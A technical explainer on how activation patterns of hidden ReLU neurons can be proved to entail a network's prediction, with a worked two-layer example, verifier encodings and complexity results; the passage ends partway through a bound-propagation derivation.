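# Neuron activation patterns that entail a network's prediction: how they are specified, verified and interpreted

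## ReLU networks, neuron states and verification queries

An activation pattern is a list of hidden neurons in a neural network, with a required state, on or off, for each. In some trained networks, every input that produces a certain pattern receives the same prediction, and a computer program can prove this. Researchers have used such proofs to specify what a network gets right and to explain why it makes a prediction. The subject draws on formal verification, which proves mathematical statements about software, and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

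### How a ReLU network computes

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. The input layer holds the data, for example the 784 pixel values of a small greyscale image. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation, z. The neuron then applies an activation function to z and passes on the result, its post-activation value. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The output layer computes weighted sums without a ReLU to produce one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

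Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, use an example small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, two output scores and no biases:

- N11 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- N12 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- N21 = ReLU(0.5·N11 − 0.2·N12)
- N22 = ReLU(−0.5·N11 + 0.1·N12)
- y1 = N21 − N22
- y2 = −N21 + N22

For the input (1, −1), the pre-activations in the first hidden layer are 1 − (−1) = 2 and 1 + (−1) = 0, so N11 = 2 and N12 = 0. In the second layer they are 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 0 = 1 and −0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = −1, so N21 = 1 and N22 = 0. The scores are therefore (1, −1), and the network predicts class 1.

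### Active and inactive neurons

A ReLU neuron is active on an input when its pre-activation is above zero, and inactive when it is zero or below. On (1, −1), N11 and N21 are active and N12 and N22 are inactive. N12's pre-activation is exactly zero, which Gopinath and colleagues count as inactive but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, count as active. The output is the same either way, since ReLU(0) = 0, but a proof has to use one convention throughout.

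The complete list of neuron states on one input is that input's activation signature. An active neuron outputs its pre-activation and an inactive one outputs zero. With the signature fixed, each neuron in the first hidden layer therefore outputs either a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, or zero. Each later layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so its pre-activations, and finally the scores, are also weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant. Each neuron's state then becomes a linear inequality on the inputs. For example, "N11 is active" means x1 − x2 > 0. Gopinath and colleagues prove that the inputs sharing a signature form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and that the network is a single linear function there.

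Four neurons allow 2⁴ = 16 signatures, but only six ever occur in the small network. The second score is always the negative of the first, so y1 alone determines the prediction.

| Active neurons | Inputs in the region | y1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| N11, N21 | x2 < x1 and x2 ≤ −x1 | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | class 1 |
| N11, N12, N21 | −x1 < x2 < (3/7)·x1 | 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2 | class 1 |
| N11, N12 | x1 > 0 and (3/7)·x1 ≤ x2 ≤ (2/3)·x1 | 0 | tie |
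| N11, N12, N22 | (2/3)·x1 < x2 < x1 | 0.4·x1 − 0.6·x2 | class 2 |
| N12, N22 | x2 ≥ x1 and x2 > −x1 | −0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2 | class 2 |
| none | x1 ≤ x2 ≤ −x1 | 0 | tie |

For instance, the input (4, 3) gives N11 = 1, N12 = 7, N21 = 0 and N22 = 0.2, so the scores are (−0.2, 0.2) and the prediction is class 2. These pieces are usually called "linear regions", but their number depends on the definition. Two rows of the table share the function 0, so the network has six regions counting signatures and five counting distinct functions. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found many non-equivalent definitions in the literature and showed that counting the regions of a large network is generally intractable.

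### Verification as a search for an exception

A verifier is a program that checks whether statements of the form "every input that meets this assumption gives an output that meets this conclusion" are true. Its query combines the network's equations, the assumption and the negation of the conclusion, and the verifier searches for an input that satisfies all of them. If one exists, the query is satisfiable and that input is a counterexample. Otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable, which proves the statement.

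Suppose the assumption is that x1 lies between 0.2 and 1.8 and x2 between −1.8 and −0.2, a square centred on (1, −1), and the conclusion is that class 1 wins. The verifier then searches for a point in the square where y1 ≤ y2. A quick first attempt is to compute the lowest and highest value each neuron can take, using each layer's bounds to compute the next layer's. N11 lies between 0.4 and 3.6, and N12 between 0 and 1.6. From these bounds alone, the pre-activation of N21 could be as low as 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = −0.12. That would make N21 inactive and leave the scores tied at zero, so the bounds do not prove that class 1 wins throughout the square.

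The statement is true, but the bounds are too loose to prove it because they combine extremes that never occur together. N11 falls to 0.4 only at (0.2, −0.2), where N12 is 0, while N12 reaches 1.6 only at (1.8, −0.2). Splitting the problem on the state of N12 makes the bounds tight enough. With N12 inactive, the pre-activation of N21 is 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2, which is at least 0.2 in the square. With N12 active, it is 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2, also at least 0.2. N22 is inactive in both cases, so class 1 has the higher score throughout the square and the query is unsatisfiable. If the square is enlarged to extend two units from its centre in each direction, it contains the point (0, 1), where the scores are (−0.1, 0.1), and the verifier can return that point as a counterexample.

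A verifier that stops after computing bounds is incomplete. Its proofs are correct, but it sometimes returns "unknown" for a true statement. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) defines a complete verifier as one that must either produce a violating input or prove that none exists. One way to do this is to split on neuron states until nothing remains undecided. In practice, complete verifiers run under a time limit, so they too can end without an answer.

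How much the splitting buys is visible in the results of an annual contest for these programs, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. An intentionally minimal entry, SuperSimple, searched for counterexamples and then tried bounds alone. It proved 544 properties in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds with splitting and proved 1,982. On counterexamples the two were much closer, at 1,007 and 1,182. (SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so not all of the gap is due to method.)

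Altogether, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in that track, or 94%. But this is weak evidence about activation patterns, because most of the contest's benchmarks restrict the input to a small set around a data point or to part of the input space. The proofs also may not hold for the running software, because many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round. Ladner and colleagues warn that the classification of a counterexample very close to a boundary can change depending on how the network is run.

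### Why free neuron states make the problem hard

A solver may have to split on each neuron whose state the assumption leaves open. In the worst case, a network with n ReLU neurons produces 2ⁿ linear sub-problems (*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). The networks in ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones that appears throughout this literature, have only 300 neurons each, but 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues nevertheless verified properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017), using a solver that delays splitting as long as possible.

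No known method avoids the explosion in every case. The search for a counterexample is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems whose solutions are easy to check but for which no known algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Katz and colleagues argued this in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange later found and repaired gaps in the argument. The original proof of membership in the family was to guess an input, run the network and check the output, but the guessed input might need an enormous number of digits to write down. In the repaired version, one guesses the state of every ReLU neuron instead. With the states fixed, only a linear program remains (a set of linear equations and inequalities), which can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore comes from the unknown states, and if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded, the whole problem can be solved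 in polynomial time, however many inputs and outputs the network has.

Proofs of hardness encode a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, as a ReLU network. The puzzle is to find truth values that make every clause in a list true, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and equals 0 if all three are 0. The network has one such unit per clause, plus a few neurons to keep the inputs at 0 or 1. A counterexample to "the clauses never all hold" is then a solution to the puzzle. Sälzer and Lange show that a single hidden layer and a single output are enough for hardness.

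Verification can be hard even without the finely tuned weights of such contrived networks. Soltanalian added small random noise to every weight and bias and proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact verifier can run in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every network. Limiting the number of inputs does not generally remove the difficulty either. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved related problems hard even when input dimension is the measure of difficulty. These are worst-case results, and Soltanalian notes that the noise theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The results do explain why the choice of assumption matters so much, since an assumption that fixes many neuron states leaves the verifier fewer cases to split.

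### Balls around reference inputs

Most published queries assume that the input lies close to some reference input. Suppose the network places an input x in class i, and let Fᵢ be the score of class i. For a given radius ε, the statement to prove is that Fᵢ(x′) > Fⱼ(x′) for every other class j and every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate. These x′ form a box around x, like the square around (1, −1) above. The box is a ball in the L∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any single coordinate. Such queries are meant to help defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to flip the prediction.

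Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, describe typical queries of this kind. One benchmark used 15 correctly classified test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with radii of 0.03 and 0.05. Pixels are scaled from 0 for black to 1 for white, so a radius of 0.05 lets each pixel change by up to a twentieth of the range.

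Activation patterns were proposed as specifications in response to the complaint that such balls are far too small to cover new data. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) measured the L∞ distance between all pairs of MNIST images with the same label. In every class, even the closest pair was well over 0.05 apart, so a proof for a ball of that radius around one handwritten 3 covers no other 3 in the dataset. The paper calls 0.05 the largest radius in the 2021 competition. That is right for MNIST, but one benchmark on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, allowed radii up to 16/255, or about 0.063.

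Better verifiers would not solve this, because some of the statements they would have to prove are false. Geng and colleagues show a test image of a 1 and its nearest training image. An adversarial example, which the network misreads as an 8, is only 0.2 away from the training image, closer than the test image is. Any ball around the training image that is wide enough to reach the test image therefore also contains the adversarial example, so the network does not give every image in the ball the same label, and no verifier can prove that it does. By their count, balls around the training images covered 0% of the test images, while one proved activation pattern covered 84% of the test images of the digit 1.

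The comparison is somewhat unfair to balls. L∞ distance is the largest difference at any single pixel, so two images whose strokes are nearly identical but offset by one pixel can be almost as far apart as black and white. Balls were also never meant to cover unseen digits. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) criticise balls on the same grounds in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, but grant that they are a fair test of robustness. A user could also draw a new ball around each image as it arrives, but this would take one query per image and require trusting the network's prediction at the centre. It would also never yield a statement, proved in advance, that covers a good part of a class.

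The same paper illustrates the difference on ACAS Xu, for head-on encounters in which the network advises a weak left turn. The inputs that receive this advice form an irregular shape. Balls around three reference points covered 4.23% of it, while an activation pattern learned from inputs across the whole shape covered 26.36%. The pattern can follow the irregular outline because it constrains the states of hidden neurons and sets no limit on distance from any reference input.

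## What an activation-pattern property says

An activation pattern is a pair (A, D) of disjoint sets of hidden neurons. An input follows the pattern if it makes every neuron in A active and every neuron in D inactive. The other hidden neurons can be in either state. In the small network of Gopinath and colleagues, for example, the input (1, −1) follows the pattern {N11 active, N12 inactive}, as does any other input that has the same effect on those two neurons, regardless of the states of N21 and N22.

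A pattern property is a statement of this form:

> For all x, if x follows the pattern, then the network predicts class c.

"Predicts class c" means that the score for c is strictly higher than every other score. Gopinath and colleagues also allow other conclusions about the scores, but their worked examples use this one.

The property's conclusion is about the network's prediction, which may be wrong. Among the MNIST test images, Geng and colleagues found one labelled 7 that follows their proved pattern for the digit 1. The network predicts 1 for this image, as the proof guarantees, so the image is not a counterexample. A property about correct predictions would need the true label of every possible input, and true labels exist only for a dataset.

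"For all x" also needs a domain. In the 2019 definition, x can be any list of real numbers of the right length, including one that is not a valid image. Other proofs cover fewer inputs. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that finds patterns and passes them to a verifier. The verifier considers only inputs in which each coordinate lies within its range among the data points that follow the pattern. An input outside those ranges can follow the pattern and still get another prediction.

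Properties in this field rarely mention hidden neurons. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) covers only properties of input–output behaviour. The standard query language for verifiers had the same limit until *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) added a way to constrain hidden values. An activation-pattern property is still a statement about inputs and outputs, because the input determines the state of every hidden neuron, so a pattern picks out a definite set of inputs. But that set depends on the network under test, and if the network is retrained, the same pattern picks out different inputs.

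### Coarser, more specific and minimal patterns

Freeing a neuron makes a pattern coarser, and fixing another makes it more specific. Every input that follows a pattern also follows all coarser versions of it, so a property that holds for a pattern also holds for every more specific version. It may not hold for a coarser version, which can include more inputs.

Two papers by Geng and colleagues use P ≤ Q in opposite senses. It means that P is the more specific pattern in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, but the coarser one in the later *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*. The word "subsumes" is even less consistent. In the earlier paper, the more specific pattern subsumes the coarser one, while the later paper uses the word in one direction in a figure caption and in the other direction in the main text.

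The coverage of a pattern is the share of inputs that follow it. Gopinath and colleagues, who call this "support", define it as a probability under some distribution of inputs, but in practice researchers count the inputs in a dataset that follow the pattern. The more inputs a pattern covers, the less likely the property is to be true. For each digit in MNIST, Geng and colleagues built four patterns, each more specific than the last. The least specific pattern for 0 covered 967 of the 980 test images of 0, but 20 images of other digits also followed it. The next covered 775 images of 0 and one image of another digit, and the most specific covered 111 images of 0 and none of other digits.

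A pattern is minimal if its property is true but freeing any one of its neurons makes the property false. It is enough to test neurons one at a time. If the property stayed true after freeing several neurons, it would also stay true after freeing only one of them, because the pattern with one neuron freed is more specific.

### A proof by hand

On the small network, the pattern {N11 active, N12 inactive} entails class 1. Suppose that x follows it.

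1. N11 is active, so x1 − x2 > 0 and N11 = x1 − x2.
2. N12 is inactive, so N12 = 0.
3. The pre-activation of N21 is 0.5·N11 − 0.2·N12 = 0.5·(x1 − x2). This is positive, so N21 = 0.5·(x1 − x2).
4. The pre-activation of N22 is −0.5·(x1 − x2). This is negative, so N22 = 0.
5. The margin between the scores is y1 − y2 = 2·(N21 − N22) = x1 − x2, which is positive by step 1.

The pattern is also minimal, meaning that both constraints are needed to guarantee class 1. Without the constraint on N12, the pattern is {N11 active}, which (4, 3) satisfies even though it gets class 2. Without the constraint on N11, the pattern is {N12 inactive}, which (0, 0) satisfies. At (0, 0), all four neurons output zero and the scores tie, so class 1 does not have the single highest score.

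If the conclusion is only y1 ≥ y2, which allows ties, the pattern no longer needs to require that N11 be active. When N12 is inactive, either N11 is active and the proof above applies, or every neuron outputs zero and the scores are equal. Whether a pattern is minimal therefore depends on the exact conclusion, including whether it uses > or ≥.

Some published queries miss ties. In an example on their conference slides, Geng and colleagues search only for inputs where the rival score is strictly higher, and Gopinath and colleagues describe their query the same way in *Prophecy*. Such a query finds no exception on {N12 inactive}, even though every input with x1 ≤ x2 ≤ −x1 gives a tie.

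The treatment of zero also matters. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) counts a pre-activation of zero as compatible with both states. Under that convention, (0, 0) also follows {N11 active, N12 inactive}, so the strict version of the property is false. A proof covers every input in its domain, so a single tie refutes the strict version, even though exact ties and zeros are presumably rare on real images.

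A prediction can have several minimal patterns of different sizes. For example, {N21 active} entails class 1 on its own. If N21 is active, then 0.5·N11 > 0.2·N12, so 0.5·N11 is also greater than 0.1·N12 and N22 must be inactive. The margin is then 2·N21, which is positive. This pattern fixes one neuron, while {N11 active, N12 inactive} fixes two. It covers every input that the two-neuron pattern covers, as well as others such as (1, 0), on which N12 is active. Neither pattern is coarser than the other, because the order compares lists of neurons and these two lists have none in common. A minimal pattern therefore does not necessarily have the fewest neurons or cover the most inputs.

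### The shape of the set of inputs

Closed patterns have a simple geometric description. A pattern is closed if, whenever it fixes a neuron, it also fixes every neuron that feeds into that neuron, directly or through others. For example, {N11 active, N12 inactive} is closed because only the inputs feed into N11 and N12, but {N21 active} is not, because it leaves out the neurons that feed into N21.

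Gopinath and colleagues prove that the inputs following a closed pattern are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities, one for each neuron in the pattern. The inequality has the form w·x + b > 0 for an active neuron and w·x + b ≤ 0 for an inactive one, where the weights w and the constant b come from the network. Each inequality restricts the inputs to one side of a flat boundary, so the inputs that satisfy all of them form a convex set.

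The proof is by induction on layers, like the earlier argument for activation signatures. In the first hidden layer, every pre-activation is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Because the pattern is closed, a later neuron in it receives values only from neurons that the pattern also fixes. If the pre-activations of those neurons are weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant, so is the later neuron's, and its required state is one linear inequality on x. Conversely, an input that satisfies all the inequalities follows the pattern, as one can check layer by layer.

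For {N11 active, N12 inactive}, the two inequalities are x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which describe a wedge with its tip at the origin. The neurons that a closed pattern leaves unconstrained can switch on and off within the region without changing its shape.

If a pattern is not closed, the set of inputs that follow it may not be convex. For example, the pattern {N21 inactive} entails that class 1 does not win, since y1 = −N22 can never exceed y2 = N22. The inputs (4, 2) and (−4, −4) both follow this pattern, but their midpoint, (0, −1), does not. At the midpoint, N11 = 1 and N12 = 0, so the pre-activation of N21 is 0.5, making N21 active.

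The pattern {N21 inactive} is a layer pattern, meaning that it fixes neurons in only one hidden layer. The inputs that follow a layer pattern form a union of convex regions, one for each combination of states of the earlier neurons that feed into it. Fixing those states as well gives a closed pattern, whose region is convex, and every input that follows the layer pattern follows exactly one of these closed patterns. For the layer pattern {N21 active}, N11 and N12 have four combinations of states. No input follows the two with N11 inactive. The other two give the regions "x2 < x1 and x2 ≤ −x1" and "−x1 < x2 < (3/7)·x1". With k earlier neurons there can be up to 2ᵏ regions, although many may be empty.

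A closed pattern defines a convex region, but one that reaches deep into a network has to fix a great many neurons, so few inputs follow it. For the digit 5 on an MNIST network, Gopinath and colleagues list one closed pattern, reaching into the sixth hidden layer, with a support of one image. A layer pattern for the same digit fixes six neurons in the tenth layer and has a support of 3,075. The inputs that follow such a layer pattern may include images that look quite different but that the network treats alike by that depth. Gopinath and colleagues warn against choosing a layer too close to the output, where a pattern can amount to little more than the prediction itself. {N21 active} is already close to that, since it is true exactly when this network predicts class 1.

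A closed pattern written as inequalities no longer refers to hidden neurons. It becomes what Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, calls an oblique rule, whose condition combines linear inequalities on the input alone. Translating a pattern into this form does not by itself make the property easy to check. Wurm shows that checking oblique rules on ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, so finding an exception to one is as hard in the worst case as the other verification problems on such networks.

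### Three properties of class patterns

A class pattern is the set of neuron states that all or most training inputs of one class share. Geng and colleagues define three properties for such patterns. Let Pᵢ be the pattern for class i and Fᵢ(x) the network's score for class i on input x.

- Pattern robustness: Fᵢ(x) > Fⱼ(x) for every other class j and every x that follows Pᵢ.
- Augmented robustness: the same inequality, but only for those x that follow Pᵢ and also lie in a ball of radius ε around a reference input that the network places in class i.
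- Non-ambiguity: no input follows the patterns of two different classes.

Pattern robustness is the pattern property defined above, with the whole input space as its domain. It implies augmented robustness for any ball. Ordinary robustness throughout a ball also implies augmented robustness on that ball, whatever the pattern.

Combining a region with an activation pattern is useful because the two together can entail a prediction that neither entails alone. Consider the square around (1, −1) where x1 lies between 0 and 2 and x2 between −2 and 0. Class 1 does not win throughout the square, because (0, 0) is a tie. {N11 active} does not entail class 1 either, because N11 is active at (4, 3) but class 1 does not win there. Now suppose that x is in the square and N11 is active. Since x2 is at most zero, x1 + x2 cannot exceed x1 − x2, so N12 is at most N11. The pre-activation of N21 is then at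 least 0.5·N11 − 0.2·N11 = 0.3·N11, which is positive, so N21 is active and class 1 wins.

In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues accept a class pattern as a specification if it has either kind of robustness, and note that augmented robustness can always be achieved by shrinking the ball. This makes the criterion easy to meet. ReLU networks are continuous, so if class i has the strictly highest score at the reference input, it also has the highest score throughout some small ball around that input, whether or not the inputs there follow the pattern. The strength of an augmented robustness result therefore depends on the ball's radius and the share of the ball that follows the pattern.

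If P₁ requires a neuron to be active and P₂ requires it to be inactive, no input can follow both, so non-ambiguity holds immediately. Geng and colleagues write that the property "doesn't hold" in this case, but this is a slip. It does hold, for the very reason they give, which is that one input cannot both activate and deactivate the same neuron. If the patterns don't disagree on any neuron, a verifier has to search for an input that follows both. For instance, {N21 active} and {N22 active} fix different neurons, so showing that they never occur together requires the weights.

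If the patterns for classes i and j are both robust, they are also non-ambiguous, because an input that followed both would need Fᵢ > Fⱼ and Fⱼ > Fᵢ. But non-ambiguity does not imply robustness. For example, no input follows both {N11 active} and {N11 inactive}, yet neither is robust when the first is used as a pattern for class 1 and the second for class 2. The input (4, 3) follows the first but gets class 2, and (0, 0) follows the second but gets a tie. Non-ambiguity is best treated as a sanity check on patterns whose robustness is still unproved.

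### Empty, full and impossible patterns

The empty pattern fixes no neurons, so every input follows it and its coverage is 100%. It entails class c only if the network predicts c for every input, in which case it is the only minimal pattern for c.

An activation signature, at the other extreme, fixes every neuron. This determines which linear function the network computes, but not necessarily its prediction. Consider a network with one input x, one hidden neuron N = ReLU(x), and scores y1 = N and y2 = 1. The neuron is active at x = 2, where class 1 wins, and also at x = 0.5, where class 2 wins. So {N active} does not entail class 1, and no other pattern on this network does either. Gopinath and colleagues handle such cases by adding the conclusion as a further condition, here x > 1. For a prediction this adds only linear inequalities, so the region stays convex. The resulting condition guarantees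 the prediction, but it is no longer purely a pattern of neuron states.

There are also patterns that no input can produce. N21 is active only if N11 is greater than 0.4·N12, and N22 is active only if N11 is less than 0.2·N12. Since N12 is never negative, these conditions cannot both hold, so no input follows {N21 active, N22 active}. The pattern therefore entails class 1, but it also entails class 2 and every other conclusion, because a statement about all inputs that follow a pattern is true when no such inputs exist.

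Logicians call such statements vacuously true, and they are a familiar problem for engineers who verify hardware. *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying chip designs, gives the example of requiring that every request is eventually granted. A system that never receives a request satisfies this requirement.

A minimal pattern can be vacuous. No input follows {N11 inactive, N21 active}, because N21's pre-activation cannot rise above zero when N11 is inactive. The pattern therefore entails class 2 vacuously. Removing either condition breaks the entailment, since {N21 active} gives class 1 and {N11 inactive} admits the tie at (0, 0). So this worthless pattern still meets the definition of a minimal pattern for class 2.

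Almost all patterns that fix every neuron are vacuous. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, use the term "activation pattern" only for these full assignments. They estimate that a randomly initialised network with N neurons and n inputs has on average at most about Nⁿ/n! non-empty regions, and in their experiments the number changed little during training. For a network with five inputs and 300 neurons, the size of an ACAS Xu network, that bound is about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible assignments.

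A pattern's property is not vacuous if at least one input follows the pattern, so any proved pattern with coverage above zero on real data meets this condition. Augmented robustness needs more care, because its definition does not require the reference input to follow the pattern. Of the 980 test images of 0, 205 did not follow the second-coarsest pattern that Geng and colleagues built for that digit. A proof of augmented robustness around one of these images does not cover the image itself, and it is vacuous if no other input in the ball follows the pattern.

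### Rules that hold only on data

If every input in a dataset that follows a pattern gets the same prediction, that is evidence that the pattern entails the prediction, but not proof, because there may be exceptions outside the dataset. Most candidate properties are found from this kind of evidence. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath and colleagues report three rules that made no errors on the training data of an MNIST network. One was a pattern of active and inactive neurons that 917 training images followed, all of them correctly classified as 2. Of the held-out images that followed it, 94.66% were 2s that the network classified correctly. The other images refute the rule, which says that any image following the pattern is correctly classified as 2. They don't necessarily refute the weaker claim that the network always predicts 2 for such images, because they may be other digits that the network also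 classified as 2.

Another of the three rules was also right on all the held-out images. It used numerical thresholds on neuron values, a generalisation of patterns that the tool also supports. Even a perfect score on held-out images doesn't show that a rule holds on untested inputs, including adversarial examples, which people search for deliberately.

For large networks, where a proof may be infeasible, Gopinath and colleagues suggest claiming only that the conclusion holds with probability at least τ, given that an input follows the pattern. Unlike a pattern property, this claim depends on a distribution of inputs. It can hold with τ = 0.999 even if an attacker can easily find exceptions, because attackers do not draw their inputs from that distribution.

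The name also causes confusion because it has two meanings. Geng and colleagues call their patterns "neural activation patterns", or NAPs, but Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, use the same name for groups of inputs that produce similar activation values across a layer. A clustering algorithm finds the groups, and a person looks at the images in each one to guess what concept the layer has learned, such as a sulphur butterfly. The groups do not require any neuron to be in a particular state, and an input's membership in a group entails nothing about the network's output. Bäuerle and colleagues say they did not design the method to explain predictions.

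## Encoding an active or inactive neuron as constraints

A verifier works with equations and inequalities between numbers, so proving a pattern property requires translating "N11 is active" into that form. The right translation depends on the kind of verifier. Most verifiers give each hidden neuron two variables, one for its pre-activation z and one for its output.

The hand proof above shows that the pattern {N11 active, N12 inactive} entails class 1 on the small network. The corresponding query is a search for numbers that satisfy every line of this table.

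| Part of the query | Constraints |
|---|---|
| First-layer sums | z11 = x1 − x2, z12 = x1 + x2 |
| N11 active | N11 = z11, z11 ≥ 0 |
| N12 inactive | N12 = 0, z12 ≤ 0 |
| Second-layer sums | z21 = 0.5·N11 − 0.2·N12, z22 = −0.5·N11 + 0.1·N12 |
| Free neurons | N21 = max(0, z21), N22 = max(0, z22) |
| Scores | y1 = N21 − N22, y2 = −N21 + N22 |
| Negated conclusion | y1 ≤ y2 |

If no such numbers exist, the pattern entails class 1. Only the two max functions are nonlinear, and both belong to neurons that the pattern leaves free. With more than two classes, a counterexample is an input on which some other class scores at least as high as class 1. A verifier can therefore check the other classes one at a time, which takes nine queries for a network that recognises ten digits.

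### Replacing the ReLU

Marabou, a verifier used for several of the proofs in this field, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It keeps a current value for every variable and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Ordinary simplex only has to repair variables that are outside their bounds, but Marabou also repairs pairs of variables that violate the equation output = max(0, z).

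To force a neuron to be active, Geng and colleagues delete its max equation and add two linear constraints, output = z and z ≥ 0. For an inactive neuron, they add output = 0 and z ≤ 0 instead. Deleting the max equation is meant only to speed up solving. A query that kept it and added z ≥ 0 would have the same solutions, but the solver might spend time on a case split that the pattern makes unnecessary. Marabou has a similar shortcut built in, though Geng and colleagues note that the user cannot control when it applies. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues had to modify the earlier Reluplex solver before it could constrain hidden neurons.

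When encoding an active ReLU neuron, it is easy to constrain the neuron's output by mistake instead of its pre-activation z. The output is never negative, so "output ≥ 0" holds on every input and constrains nothing. For an inactive neuron, either variable works, because "output ≤ 0" and "z ≤ 0" pick out the same inputs.

### One binary variable per neuron

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables can take only whole values. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, give the usual encoding of a ReLU in this form. Suppose that z always lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. Write a for the neuron's output and d for a variable that is either 0 or 1. The ReLU then becomes four inequalities:

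1. a ≥ 0
2. a ≥ z
3. a ≤ u·d
4. a ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

Setting d = 1 makes the neuron active. The fourth inequality becomes a ≤ z, which together with the second gives a = z, and the first then gives z ≥ 0. The third becomes a ≤ u, which already holds. Setting d = 0 makes the neuron inactive. The third inequality becomes a ≤ 0, which together with the first gives a = 0, and the second then gives z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes z ≥ l, which already holds. Fixing d therefore leaves exactly the constraints that replace the ReLU in Marabou, and a pattern is added to the program as one equation per neuron, d = 1 or d = 0.

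This is called a big-M encoding, because l and u serve as constants large enough to switch an inequality off. They must be true bounds. If u is too small, the program excludes inputs on which z is larger, and it can then "prove" a false property. True bounds also require a bounded domain. On the small network, if x1 and x2 can be any real numbers, z12 has no lower or upper bound, so the third and fourth inequalities for N12 cannot be written when it is free. Only free neurons need bounds. The problem is mild for images, since pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

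### The triangle relaxation for free neurons

Solving a mixed-integer program is NP-hard in general. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time but also allows combinations of z and a that no ReLU produces.

Eliminating d shows which combinations these are. The third inequality allows a larger a as d grows, while the fourth allows a smaller one, because l is negative. The best compromise is where the two limits meet, at d = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this into the third inequality gives

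a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, this describes a triangle in the (z, a) plane with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU runs along its two lower sides. Zhou and colleagues call this the Planet relaxation, after an earlier verifier.

The triangle is tight enough to verify the first example, the square around (1, −1) with x1 between 0.2 and 1.8 and x2 between −1.8 and −0.2. On this square, z12 lies between −1.6 and 1.6, so the triangle gives N12 ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2 + 1.6). N11 is active throughout, so N11 = x1 − x2. The pre-activation of N21 is then at least 0.5·(x1 − x2) − 0.1·(x1 + x2 + 1.6) = 0.4·x1 − 0.6·x2 − 0.16. This bound is smallest at (0.2, −0.2), where it equals 0.04, so N21 is active everywhere in the square. A similar calculation shows that N22 is inactive, so the network predicts class 1. Simple interval bounds were inconclusive because they gave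 a lower bound of −0.12 for N21's pre-activation. The true minimum is 0.2, so the triangle bound still loses most of the margin, and such losses add up in a deeper network.

Zhou and colleagues prove that setting d = 0 has the same effect as setting u = 0 in the triangle, and that setting d = 1 has the same effect as setting l = 0. Either setting reduces the triangle to a line segment, so fixing a neuron's state makes the relaxation exact for that neuron.

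### A multiplier in bound propagation

Solving a linear program for every neuron is too slow for large networks, so many verifiers use bound propagation instead. They start with the margin between two scores, replace each uncertain ReLU with a straight line above or below it, and work back through the layers until they have a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the input. A single formula then gives the minimum of this bound over the input box. But the formula cannot include a condition on a hidden neuron, so the minimum is taken over the whole box, including inputs that do not follow the pattern.

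*Beta-CROWN* (2021) brings the condition in through a multiplier, a standard device from optimisation. Let f(x) be the margin, C the box of inputs, and suppose the pattern requires z(x) ≥ 0. Then for any number β ≥ 0,

min of f(x) over x in C with z(x) ≥ 0
≥ min of f(x) − β·z(x) over x in C with z(x) ≥ 0
≥ min of f(x) − β·z(x) over all x in C.

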